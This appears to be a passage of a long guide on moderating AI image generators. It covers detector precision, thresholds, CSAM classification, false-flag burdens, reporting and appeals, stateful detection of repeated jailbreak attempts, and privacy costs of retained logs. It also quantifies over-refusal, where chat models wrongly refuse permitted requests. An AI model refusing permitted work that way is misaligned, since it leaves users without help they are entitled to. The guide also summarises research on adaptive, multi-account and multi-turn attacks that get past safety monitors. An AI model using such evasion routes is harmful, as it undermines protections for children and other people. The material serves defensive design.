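| 1 in 100 | 17.5 million | 5.5 million | 76% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.75 million | 5.6 million | 24% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 175,000 | 5.6 million | 3% | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 17,500 | 5.6 million | 0.3% | 22% |

The number of false flags barely changes from row to row, because nearly all images are harmless in every row. With one check, half the flags are correct when about 1 image in 300 is forbidden.

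Prevalence also varies within a service, so an operator can handle flags differently depending on the type of image. Suppose edits to uploaded photographs of people make up 1% of all images but half of the forbidden ones. Prevalence among those edits would be 1 in 200, and the same single check would have a precision of 61% there, compared with 1.6% on everything else. The operator could send flags on those edits to reviewers and handle the rest automatically. Repeated flags on one account can also raise the odds that a flag is correct.

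### A threshold for each action

A detector with a precision of 3% may still be good enough to trigger a mild response, such as refusing a request. At a false positive rate of 0.14%, someone who makes 20 harmless images a week would get a wrong refusal about once every eight months, and most people would not mind much and would try again. If the operator instead closed an account after every flag, it could shut out as many as 5.6 million innocent people a week.

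The operator therefore needs a separate threshold for each action. Let p be the probability that a flagged image is forbidden, M the harm of doing nothing when it is, and W the harm of acting when it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W / (W + M).

For example, an operator might consider showing a forbidden image 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one. It should refuse whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. If it considers wrongly closing an account nine times as bad as leaving a rule-breaker's account open, it should close accounts only when p is above 90%. People will disagree about the weights, but writing them down makes the disagreement visible. The weights should also differ by subject, since a sexual image of a real child does far more harm than a bloody fantasy scene.

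In this rule, p is the precision of the flags just above the threshold, which is usually lower than the average for all flags. Suppose the 200,000 highest-scoring flags in the example contain 140,000 forbidden images. The other 5.6 million flags would then contain only 35,200, or 0.6%. The average precision of 3% exceeds the 1% required for a refusal, but the precision of these lower-scoring flags doesn't, so the operator should raise its threshold.

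An operator can't use a detector's score as p. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of such images are forbidden, especially on traffic unlike the training data. To estimate the actual percentage, the operator has to sample its own traffic from each band of scores and have people label the samples. Published error rates help it choose a starting threshold. Without them, according to Tech Policy Press, child-safety teams set thresholds incorrectly, put reviewers in the wrong places and sometimes give up on the tools.

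Missed images are much harder to count than false alarms. In the example, about 1 in 17,800 unflagged images is forbidden. Finding 30 of them by random sampling would mean reviewing more than 500,000 images, which would take about 4,400 hours. The operator can reduce this work by sampling heavily just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be common, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. But a well-disguised request may score close to zero, so the operator still needs a small random sample and a way for people to report images that got through.

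### The cost of refusing too much

Over-refusal means refusing requests that the rules allow. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-4o image generation is unusually helpful because it reports results for both over-refusals and missed violations, with and without refusals by the chat model.

| | Without chat-model refusals | With chat-model refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour | 0.955 | 0.971 |
| Correct compliance with permitted requests | 0.941 | 0.856 |

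The refusals cut unsafe outcomes from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrong refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the refusals would prevent 0.016 unsafe outcomes per 10,000 requests and add about 850 wrong refusals, or about 53,000 for each unsafe outcome prevented. The real ratio is probably much lower, because tests of over-refusal tend to use permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones. If only 1 in 100 permitted requests on the live service were like those in the test, and the chat model never wrongly refused the others, the ratio would be about 530 to 1.

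An operator that considers an unsafe image 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal should reject even that trade. A much larger weight seems right for sexual images of children or of real people, and the wrong refusals could easily be worthwhile there. A single strictness setting for all subjects will therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others.

#### Testing for over-refusal

The benchmark *OVERT* (2025) has 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 unsafe ones across nine safety categories. An automatic process wrote the harmless prompts to resemble ones that image generators tend to refuse by mistake. An operator needs both sets, because a generator that refuses nothing would score perfectly on the harmless prompts.

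The harmless set is meant to be difficult, so a 20% refusal rate on it wouldn't mean a product wrongly refuses 20% of its users' requests. The set is more useful for comparing versions of a product, such as before and after a threshold change.

Synthetic prompts may also differ from what people type. An operator can fill some of the gaps with cases from its own platform, particularly requests that reviewers allowed after an appeal.

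### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

The classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 is the best-documented production detector for this material. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers tests on stored examples and tests on live traffic separately, and has a section on interpreting precision in the live tests. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card explains why a detector's precision on examples held out of training can differ greatly from its precision on real traffic. A large part of the reason is that the material is far more prevalent in a test set than in ordinary uploads.

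OpenAI's headline result, 48% fewer flags for roughly the same number of abusive images, avoids some of this problem by comparing two tools on user uploads. If the old tool made N flags with precision q, both tools found about q × N abusive images, and the new one made only 0.52 × N flags. Its precision is therefore

q × N / (0.52 × N) ≈ 1.92 × q,

which matches the doubling that OpenAI reports.

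Because the new classifier's precision can't exceed 100%, the old tool's precision, q, can't exceed about 52%. At least 48% of the old tool's flags must have been false, and the share was probably higher, because the new classifier surely makes some mistakes. False flags fell by more than 48%, since all the flags that disappeared were false. If the old precision was 25%, false flags fell by 64%, and an innocent user's risk of being flagged would fall by the same proportion.

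A doubling doesn't establish that precision is high, because it could mean going from 2% to 4%. Results from OpenAI's early partners, which Newsroom America also reports, give a better idea, though each measured something different:

- At fal, which hosts generative models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is precision at a strict threshold. The other 28% weren't necessarily innocent, since an image can break a different rule or be borderline.
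- At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That can't tell us the precision, because reviewers may confirm a violation and choose a milder penalty.
- SafetyKit, which makes moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall for one kind of material, and it says nothing about false alarms.

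#### Unequal recall

The classifier missed 38.7% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children (61.3% recall), compared with 9.7% to 15.5% for the other racial groups (84.5% to 90.3% recall). It was therefore about 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss an abuse image tagged as showing a Black child.

Rodriguez and colleagues call the gap a serious concern and say OpenAI should be expected to investigate the causes and show improvement. Other makers publish no such figures, so nobody can tell whether their tools do better. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar biases elsewhere, given the disparities already documented in text moderation and image filtering. They add that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which makes it harder to tell what the classifier is responding to.

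The article is favourable to the card overall, but it isn't entirely independent of the project. Camille François, who co-wrote it, is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to ROOST's free review software. The strongest evidence in the card's favour is that it includes numbers that reflect badly on the product.

Adjusting the threshold can't fully fix the gap. Lowering it for everyone would catch more images of Black children but also add false flags across all groups. Setting a different threshold for each group would require software to guess each child's race, and some guesses would be wrong. Better training examples are a more promising remedy. In the meantime, an operator can send lower-scoring images to reviewers when other evidence, such as a suspicious prompt, points to abuse.

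ROOST reports that the card also lists weaker performance on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI hasn't tested the classifier on video. An operator that runs the classifier on frames sampled from a video is therefore using it in a way OpenAI hasn't tested.

#### Classifiers and proxies

Some vendors avoid training on abuse images by combining a nudity detector with an age estimator. Tech Policy Press says this method can miss abuse when the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. It probably also produces different false alarms than a classifier trained on confirmed abuse. For example, it could flag a photograph of a toddler in the bath even if both parts worked perfectly, because the photograph contains both a child and nudity. The trained classifier might learn to distinguish such photographs from abuse.

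An operator that can't find out which method a vendor uses should test the product on harmless family photographs, with the owners' permission, before letting it affect anyone's account.

### Who bears the false alarms

An average false positive rate can hide a heavy burden on a few people. Suppose 1% of all images come from people whose legitimate work resembles forbidden content, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of those images. In the weekly example, this group would receive 4 million of the 5.6 million false flags. A health educator who makes 20 images a week would lose two every week, while someone outside the group who makes just as many would lose about one every two and a half years.

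False alarms would affect artists who draw nudes, doctors who need diagrams of a breast examination, and journalists illustrating stories about war or extremism. Some people wrongly flagged over self-harm prompts may be unwell themselves. Tech Policy Press warns that overly aggressive detection can put vulnerable young people under surveillance when they are looking for support, while weak detection misses real crises.

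False alarms can depend on who appears in the picture. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, examined three widely used detectors of sexual content. The detectors wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of ordinary daily activities, and made more mistakes on people with lighter skin. An image generator with a similar filter would tend to withhold harmless pictures of women more often than those of men, and users would have no obvious way to tell why.

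These detectors made more errors on lighter skin, while OpenAI's classifier misses more abuse of Black children. Both results could occur if detectors give higher scores to lighter-skinned bodies. Such detectors would wrongly flag more harmless pictures of lighter-skinned people and miss more forbidden pictures of darker-skinned people. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies covered different detectors and different content.

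Text detectors may similarly misclassify a dialect that was rare in their training data, or flag text just because it names a group. OpenAI found this kind of bias in its moderation model's hate category and wrote training sentences to reduce it. They used templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which was labeled hateful if the subject was a demographic group and safe if it was a random object such as a "black blanket".

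Adding 69,000 of these examples reduced the bias somewhat. In an earlier version of the model, it also raised the average area under the precision–recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. A higher value means the detector stays more precise as it catches more cases, so fairness and accuracy improved together here. But templates like these mainly teach the model that an insult needs a human target. They may do less for someone who names a group without insulting it, such as a teacher who wants a poster about the history of antisemitism.

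### What a wrong report can do

A false flag does the most damage when it becomes a report of child sexual abuse. US companies send these reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). In its child safety report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI says that a report to NCMEC may contain the image and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the report and passes it to the police.

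An innocent person could therefore become a suspect in a very serious crime before they know anyone has looked at their picture. They might lose an account that holds years of work, and an investigation can harm their family or career even if the police clear them. One mistake can also lead to several reports, because OpenAI may report the same user or content more than once.

The law requires operators to report apparent abuse, and a missed case may leave a child in danger, so an operator can't avoid this risk by reporting as little as possible. It can have a trained person look at the evidence before it reports. At OpenAI, human experts review material that a classifier has flagged. ROOST notes that free tools for finding new CSAM, including OpenAI's classifier, are available only to organisations that can review flagged content and report it to NCMEC.

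### What reviewers can repair

Human review works much better on a queue that already has decent precision. Suppose reviewers confirm 99% of forbidden images and wrongly confirm 1% of permitted ones. If they received all 5.8 million flags from the first check, they would confirm about 173,000 forbidden images and 56,000 permitted ones, so nearly a quarter of their confirmed cases would be wrong. If they received only the images that both checks flagged, they would wrongly confirm about 560, or 0.4% of their confirmed cases. This again assumes independent errors, but people may well struggle with the same pictures that fooled the software. A second reviewer is a sensible precaution before the operator closes an account or sends a report.

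When reviewers can't examine every flag, the order they work in greatly affects how many forbidden images they see. Fifty people spending 30 seconds on each flag could review 240,000 a week, about 4% of the first check's queue. They would see about 7,300 forbidden images if the flags were in random order and all 175,200 if the flags were perfectly ranked. OpenAI's child-safety guide for developers lists one tool made for this purpose, Google's Content Safety API, which gives each image a review priority that rises with the likelihood of abuse.

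Better ranking and precision also help protect reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that viewing a lot of traumatic material carries mental health risks, and that classifiers reduce how much of it people have to see. The 1,200 full-time reviewers in the example would need breaks, training and psychological support, so a real team would have to be larger.

#### Matching the penalty to the evidence

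Companies differ in how quickly they impose their most severe penalty. Under Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety*, any child-safety violation brings a permanent ban and, where appropriate, a report to NCMEC. This policy is defensible for a confirmed violation, but it leaves no margin for a mistaken confirmation. If an operator treated each high-confidence flag as proof and had results like fal's, 28 of every 100 bans would follow a flag that reviewers hadn't confirmed as new CSAM.

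OpenAI has added milder steps for attempts to find abusive material through ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America, the user sees a warning about the consequences, with information on where to get help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. OpenAI developed the approach with child-protection organisations and two academics who had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages.

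Warnings and 24-hour pauses suit cases where the evidence is uncertain. A pause is annoying but reversible for a person flagged by mistake, and a warning gives someone who was looking for abuse material a chance to stop. But a determined abuser gets another attempt, so an operator that has already confirmed an abuse image shouldn't issue a warning in place of a report.

#### Appeals

An appeal can restore an account or release a picture if the operator recorded what it decided and why. Someone other than whoever made the original decision should hear the appeal. That person should see the whole conversation where possible, because a prompt that looks sinister on its own may be part of a medical lecture. Small companies no longer need to build all of this themselves, since ROOST's free software, Coop, includes review queues, records, appeals and reporting to NCMEC.

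Other damage is harder to undo. A journalist who wins an appeal after three days may have missed a deadline, and reopening an account doesn't withdraw a report already sent to the police. OpenAI sends NCMEC supplemental reports when it has more information about egregious cases. An operator that discovers it reported someone by mistake should be just as quick to send a correction.

Appeals also show the operator some of its false positives, but the number of appeals is a poor measure of the total. Most people won't appeal a single refusal when they can try again, and some won't know that they can appeal. People may also be too ashamed to contest an accusation involving child abuse, even a false one. The operator should also review a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.

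## Watching accounts over time

A service that judges each request alone gives a persistent user a fresh chance every time. In OpenAI's test of Sunburst, the larger Images 2.5 model, 1.09% of prompts led to an unsafe picture that the user would have seen, and the filters blocked another 21.9%. Suppose that every attempt is an independent draw with those odds. The chance of getting at least one unsafe picture in n attempts is

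1 − (1 − 0.0109)ⁿ,

which passes 50% at 64 attempts. At six seconds a picture, that takes less than seven minutes.

Now suppose the operator suspends the account at the third block. Most attempts produce a safe picture and change nothing. Among the rest, the share that produce an unsafe picture is 0.0109 / (0.0109 + 0.219), or 4.7%. The user fails only if three blocks come before the first unsafe picture, so the chance of any success is

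1 − (0.219 / 0.2299)³ ≈ 14%.

On average, the third block comes after about 14 attempts. A limit of five blocks would raise the chance of success to 22%, and a limit of ten to 38%.

The same rule works very differently from one subject to another:

| Test category | Attempts for an even chance of one unsafe picture | Chance of any unsafe picture before the third block |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 64 | 14% |
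| Sexual | 133 | 1.7% |
| Violence and gore | 108 | 11% |
| Wrongdoing | 24 | 52% |

Counting blocks only helps if the filters block often. They stopped 89.1% of the sexual prompts, so someone trying for sexual images would usually reach the limit within four attempts. They stopped only 10.2% of the wrongdoing prompts, and a user there is more likely than not to succeed before the third block. (The sexual figure is shaky, because it probably rests on a single unsafe picture.)

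The assumption that attempts are independent is very unrealistic. A prompt that fails once will often keep failing, and some users ask for things the generator will never draw. If half of all attackers had no chance, the overall success rate could never pass 50%, however long they tried. But users can learn from a refusal that something in the request was recognisable, and from a near miss what to keep, so a skilled attacker may need far fewer than 64 attempts. OpenAI also wrote the test prompts to provoke violations, and real attackers may write better or worse ones. The calculation is useful for comparing rules, but not for forecasting how many attackers will succeed. It also covers only one account, and under the same assumptions someone with five accounts would again have slightly better than even odds of success.

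### What persistence looks like

The clearest sign of adversarial prompting is a run of nearly identical requests after a refusal. Ten similar requests without a refusal are probably ordinary revisions, such as a designer adjusting a poster. Honest people also rephrase after a refusal, so what the user changed is better evidence than the number of tries. A user who rewords the request but keeps its meaning probably hasn't accepted the refusal, unlike one who drops the forbidden element.

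Gradual drift toward a prohibited image is hard to detect because each edit may be small and harmless compared with the one before. Suppose an image check scores five successive edits of a photograph at 0.05, 0.12, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.42, and the operator blocks at 0.5. The scores rise steadily, but no edit is blocked. The operator can catch this by tracking the trend and by comparing each result with the original upload as well as the previous version. An artist gradually making a horror scene bloodier can produce the same trend, so a rising score justifies a closer look but not a penalty.

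The third pattern is a burst across linked accounts, in which several accounts that share a payment card or device send close variants of one request within a few minutes, each staying below the per-account limit. But a teacher may give thirty pupils the same prompt on the same school network, and a joke prompt that spreads on social media can bring in thousands of near-copies from strangers. Similarity across accounts is much stronger evidence of misuse when the requests also resemble something the operator has already refused.

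### How the detector works

Account-level detection, which researchers call stateful detection, turns these patterns into a routine that software can run on every request:

1. The system makes a fingerprint of the new request. This can be an embedding, which places requests with similar meanings close together, or a set of hashes computed from pieces of an image.
2. It compares the fingerprint with those of recent requests, from the same account or from all accounts.
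3. It counts how many of them are closer than some distance δ.
4. If the count reaches a limit L, the system acts. It might refuse the request, run a slower check, alert a reviewer or suspend the account.
5. It saves the new fingerprint, along with the time and the outcome, and deletes fingerprints older than a set age.

In symbols, for a fingerprint function F and recent requests x₁ to xₙ, the system acts on a request x when

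number of i with distance(F(x), F(xᵢ)) < δ is at least L.

The operator chooses three settings. A larger δ catches looser variations but matches more unrelated requests. A lower L catches attackers sooner but also stops more people who are just revising a picture. A longer memory catches patient attackers but requires keeping more of everyone's history.

### Where the method comes from

Researchers developed this kind of detection for image classifiers, which label pictures instead of making them. An attacker wants to make the classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier has to find that change by trial and error, sending thousands of slightly different pictures and checking the labels that come back.

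*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes using those variations to detect the attacker. The system stores embeddings of each user's recent pictures and measures the average distance from a new picture to its 50 nearest neighbours among them. If the average is too small, the operator cancels the account, perhaps after a random delay so that the attacker can't tell which picture caused it. The researchers set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of ordinary training pictures sent in random order.

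Two standard attacks still succeeded every time against this system, but one set off an average of 6,377 detections and the other 288. An attacker who lost an account at each detection would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to fool the classifier once. The system detected both attacks about once every 51 pictures, which is almost as soon as it could, since it needs 50 saved pictures before it can flag anything.

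That is fast against an attack that takes 14,720 pictures, but much too slow for an image generator, where an attacker has even odds of success after 64, by the earlier calculation. A detector for generators would have to act on perhaps three to ten close matches, which is weak evidence. The 0.1% false positive rate wouldn't apply to generators either, because random training pictures rarely resemble each other, while people using an image generator constantly ask for another version of the same thing.

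*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that detects attacks without relying on accounts. It hashes many small segments of each picture and compares the hashes with those from every user, so opening new accounts doesn't help. A single close match is enough to flag a picture. Blacklight caught most attacks within two to six pictures, and rejecting every flagged picture cut the attacks' success rate to 0%. It clears its records every day or two to limit storage. The design relies on harmless pictures almost never being near-copies of one another, which is a reasonable assumption for many classifiers but not for image generators.

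#### The weaknesses

Blacklight's perfect score did not hold up against attacks that adapt to the defence. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used such attacks to raise the success rate against four systems of this kind, including Blacklight, from nearly 0% in the best case to nearly 100%. The attacks work because every refusal reveals a little about what the system treats as too similar. The researchers also consider per-account histories trivial to defeat, because extra accounts are so cheap.

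Tightening the settings to catch more attacks also produces more false positives. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a similarity detector can catch at a given false positive rate. A better fingerprint can improve this trade-off, but changing δ alone can't eliminate it.

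More recent work looks for evidence beyond similarity. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) points out that a similarity detector flags stills from a security camera as an attack because they are nearly identical. Unlike the camera, an attacker chooses each picture based on the classifier's last answer, which leaves a pattern over time in the classifier's confidence scores. Checking for that pattern caught all the attack sequences and cut false positives to 6%, compared with 42% for another leading method on the same mixed traffic.

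Something similar might well work for image generators, because an honest user's revisions depend on how the picture looks, while an attacker's depend largely on what the system refused. But 6% is still far too high for suspending anyone. A generator's users also don't see confidence scores, so the method would need a different measure of how strongly each request depends on the last result.

#### Text, and groups of accounts

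An attacker can rephrase a text request completely, so matching similar wording isn't enough. Two systems published in 2026 group requests by meaning and ask a language model to judge the group. The system in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) targets cyberattacks that people split across many accounts, disguising each piece as ordinary engineering work. It scores each request with an ordinary monitor and groups it with similar requests from other users. If enough suspicion builds up in a group, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together. The system caught split attacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that read one conversation at a time, and added almost no delay to around 99% of traffic. Its advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic, which is a concern for any service with billions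 of requests.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) adapts that design to stop automated attacks that refine one prompt over thousands of tries. Once a group reaches five requests, a language model decides whether the group as a whole looks like an attack. If so, the system refuses every later request that falls into that group. The success rates of two leading attacks fell from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. When the researchers adapted the attacks to this defence, success rates rose again, in some cases to 100%. They caution that systems that link requests in other ways may not have the same weaknesses.

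The share of harmless requests that the system refused also rose, from 0.35% to 3.5%. Someone who makes 500 harmless requests a month would go from about two wrong refusals to about 18.

### Has anyone tried it on image generators?

No published test appears to have measured similarity counting on an image generator. The closest study, *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026), tested conversations, using sequences of two to five image requests that each look ordinary but together tell a hateful story. It ran 55 stories in two languages and three visual styles on five generators from Google and OpenAI. When a generator produced the whole sequence, the images conveyed the hateful story more than 80% of the time, and 99.0% of the time for GPT Image 2.

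Detectors made for image safety caught at most 34.9% of the finished stories, and a strong general vision-language model caught 67.5%. At each turn, the researchers' monitor reads all the prompts so far and can end the session before the story is complete. It caught 97.3% of the hateful sessions and wrongly stopped 1.82% of the harmless ones. When the user supplied the first picture, it caught 92.6% and stopped no harmless sessions.

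These results strongly support letting a detector see the whole conversation. The harmless sessions were close copies of the hateful ones with the hateful meaning removed, so the false positive rate on ordinary conversations could be considerably lower. But half the sessions in the test were hateful. If 1 in 10,000 real sessions were hateful and the false positive rate stayed at 1.82%, only about one flag in 190 would be correct.

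The study also does not address most of the problem in this section. The monitor keeps no data after a session ends, so a user can clear their record by starting a new chat. The researchers did not test it on a user who keeps rewording a request for one forbidden picture. To detect these users, an operator has to rely on findings from classifiers and text models, and measure the false alarm rate on its own traffic before acting on those findings.

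### What strikes cost innocent users

Under a strike rule, the detector's false flags also count as strikes. At the 0.14% false positive rate used in the previous section, someone who makes 500 harmless images a month would get an average of 0.7 false flags a month. The chance of at least one in a month is 50%, and the chance of three or more is about 3%.

That may sound tolerable for a month, but the result depends heavily on how long the operator remembers each strike. For the same person over a year, the chance of suspension under a three-strike rule would be:

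| How long strikes last | Chance of a wrongful suspension within a year |
|---|---|
| Reset every day | Less than 0.1% |
| Reset every month | 34% |
| Never reset | 99% |

Suppose one heavy user in 1,000 is an attacker, and every attacker collects three blocks in one day. Over a month, a monthly count would suspend about 34 innocent people for each attacker, while a daily count would suspend about one innocent person for every 20 attackers. The daily rule still lets a patient attacker make two blocked attempts a day indefinitely, so a longer record is also useful, but platforms should use it to refer accounts to a reviewer, not to close them.

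#### Why false flags cluster

The daily rule looks that good only because the calculation assumes that false flags occur evenly and at random. People whose work resembles forbidden content get far more of them, as the previous section explained. For a medical illustrator working on material where the detector is wrong 1% of the time, the chance of three or more false flags in a month rises from 3% to 88%.

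False flags also come in bursts. A detector that wrongly refuses a harmless prompt will probably refuse a slight rewording of it, so a user who retries twice can get three strikes within a minute from one mistake. This is especially likely to happen to people who make storyboards or product pictures, because they request many small variations, much like the security camera stills that Lee and colleagues describe. In a system that blocks whole groups of requests, one wrong decision affects everyone interested in the same topic, including people who have never used the service.

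The simplest remedy is to count a run of nearly identical requests as one strike. An attacker's fifty rewordings would then also count as one strike, so the operator needs a separate count of similar requests, which could trigger a slower but better check of the whole exchange. This check would delay an innocent user by a few seconds. Only confirmed violations from separate occasions would count towards suspension.

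### What operators say they do

Companies publish very little about how they count an account's violations. The Images 2.5 card describes both live and offline monitoring, but mentions account suspension only in its section on biological risk. For that risk, OpenAI uses reasoning models and human reviewers to review past conversations, and suspends some accounts that show ongoing patterns of misuse. The review also uses the live image monitor's judgements, and it can consider many conversations together, unlike a live check on one picture.

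Runway automatically suspends users who repeatedly break its policies, according to McDowell, who doesn't say how many violations it takes or over what period. Keeping the number private makes it harder for attackers to stay just below it, but it also prevents honest users from knowing how close they are to suspension. Runway permanently bans users for a single child safety violation, and it manually reviews all content flagged in that category. It sent 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025, or about ten a week, so a person can probably review every flag.

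OpenAI now treats attempts to find child abuse material differently from attempts to generate or upload it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that the company immediately bans anyone who tries to generate or upload such material and reports them to NCMEC. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced warnings for attempts to find it, which come with the 24-hour pause described in the previous section. The distinction makes sense because an upload is much stronger evidence than a question. But a vaguely worded request could fall under either policy, so it could lead to a 24-hour pause or to a ban and a report to NCMEC.

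Pausing an account after a blocked request is effective against persistent users because they rely on making many attempts quickly. The 64 attempts in the opening example would include about 14 blocks, so with a 24-hour pause after each one, reaching even odds of success would take about two weeks instead of seven minutes. An innocent user making 500 images a month would lose less than one day a month on average. For most kinds of forbidden image, a pause seems a better first response than suspension.

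#### When banned users come back

A banned user can open another account. OpenAI acknowledges that some people do this after a ban for illegal activity, and its investigations team looks for them. When the offender is using another company's app, OpenAI notifies the developer, who has the chance to ban the user. If a developer repeatedly fails to deal with the problem, OpenAI bans the developer.

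To find returning users, an operator has to guess which accounts belong to the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines the limits of monitoring when an operator can't link accounts. The requests alone may not show whether a set of similar ones came from one attacker with many accounts or from several unrelated people. Stricter identity checks make accounts easier to link, but they reduce privacy and exclude people who can't or won't provide documents. Device signals are less intrusive but also less reliable, because people share devices, and banning everyone who uses a particular tablet may ban the rest of the family.

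### Sharing signals through Lantern

A person banned by one company can also move to another. Lantern, a programme run by the industry group Tech Coalition since 2023, lets companies warn each other about child sexual exploitation. Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 31 member companies at the end of that year, three of them financial institutions. They shared 983,602 signals in 2025:

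| Type of signal | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 | 58.4% |
| Hashes of known material | 369,230 | 37.5% |
| Keywords and generative AI prompts | 32,729 | 3.3% |
| Account information | 6,941 | 0.7% |

Lantern mostly circulates known material, and very little of what it shares identifies accounts. But members reported acting against 31,504 accounts in 2025 as a result of it, and the true total is probably higher because reporting results is voluntary. One signal can lead to many accounts. For example, Meta shared information from an investigation into a man who was producing abuse material, and the payments company Block used it to find 18 connected Cash App accounts.

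Companies that run image generators have been late to benefit from Lantern. OpenAI had begun taking part by November 2026, according to Newsroom America. Adobe was a member in 2025 but not yet a regular contributor. The shared prompts could be especially useful to these companies, since a prompt that one company has caught may turn up on another's generator within hours. Lantern accepts only signals about child sexual exploitation, so it can't help an operator recognise someone who makes sexual images of adult celebrities or former partners.

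Sharing also spreads mistakes, since a false flag at one company could lead several others to close the person's accounts. Lantern therefore requires members to investigate a signal on their own platform before acting on it. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment*, an outside review of the programme, warns that some smaller companies may not be able to check every signal by hand before they act. Only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. Members withdrew 453 pieces of account information in 2025, but the published figures don't separate mistakes from signals that had reached the end of their retention period.

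## Privacy costs and legal limits of continuous monitoring

Most of the privacy risk of continuous monitoring comes from what the operator stores. An operator has to keep some record of a user's requests to judge the account over time, and a thief could steal that record or a court could demand it. Checking each prompt without storing it also intrudes on the user's privacy, but it avoids those two risks.

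### The records one request leaves behind

When someone uses a photo app built on OpenAI's image API to change the background in a picture of a friend, OpenAI's data terms for developers apply. Under those terms, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs", which can contain the prompt, the output and the classifiers' results, for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

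| Record | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The app and OpenAI | Up to 30 days at OpenAI |
| Uploaded photo | The app and OpenAI, which scans it for CSAM on arrival | Up to 30 days at OpenAI, or longer if the scan flags it |
| Finished picture | The user, the app and OpenAI | Up to 30 days at OpenAI |
| Detector scores | OpenAI, and the app if it runs its own checks | Up to 30 days in OpenAI's logs. Its separate moderation API stores nothing |
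| Account link | The app knows the person. OpenAI receives a random-looking string | As long as the app keeps the account |
| Reviewer's copy | Trained staff, then NCMEC and the police if OpenAI files a report | At least a year after a report, under US law |

Two apps that look identical to the user can also leave different records at OpenAI, depending on which API they use. For requests to its dedicated image endpoints, OpenAI keeps only the abuse logs. If an app generates the image in a chat through the Responses API, OpenAI by default also stores the exchange for at least 30 days. With the Conversations API, it keeps everything until someone deletes it.

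The 30-day limit doesn't cover the app's own copies. OpenAI advises developers to link every upload to a user and, after reporting a case, to keep records that could help the police identify the person. Hashing an email address hides it from a casual reader, but anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one the same way and look for a match.

Few people at OpenAI should ever see a user's holiday picture. In its 2025 account of its child-safety work, OpenAI says that its experts review content only after a classifier flags possible abuse, and that only trained specialists on the responsible teams have access.

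Hive, the moderation vendor, keeps no originals. Anthropic, however, required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic later announced an alternative that would let companies hold the data themselves. Those models aren't image generators, but the same conflict applies to image generators because some misuse shows up only across many requests, and many customers don't want their supplier to keep those requests.

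### What detection loses without the records

OpenAI offers approved business customers two alternatives to its normal logging. "Modified Abuse Monitoring" keeps customers' content out of the logs, except for uploaded images and files in rare cases. "Zero Data Retention" does the same and also stops some features from storing conversations. Both Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, work with Zero Data Retention. In return, the customer is responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules.

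Even under zero data retention, OpenAI scans every upload for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It keeps any flagged image for manual review, which is the one exception to zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the law requires the company to report apparent CSAM. A mistaken flag can therefore lead OpenAI to keep a family photograph that it would otherwise have discarded at once.

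The checks on a single request work as well as before, because they need only the prompt, the upload and the finished picture. If the app resends the earlier conversation with each message, they can also track how an edit gradually changes over that conversation. But OpenAI can no longer connect a refused request with a reworded version in a new chat, or with the same request from another account. It also has no old traffic to test an improved detector on, and no copy of its own to consult when a user appeals.

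The app can do some of this work if it keeps its own history, but a different company then holds the records, and it may have weaker security and no safety team. When an app advertises "zero retention", it may be referring only to the model provider's records and not its own.

OpenAI has two in-between arrangements for other products. In one, it stores encrypted content that its staff can't normally read. In the other, it keeps content that its classifiers flag, and people may review it. Neither covers the dedicated image endpoints, so developers of image apps have fewer options.

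### The objections, and the evidence for them

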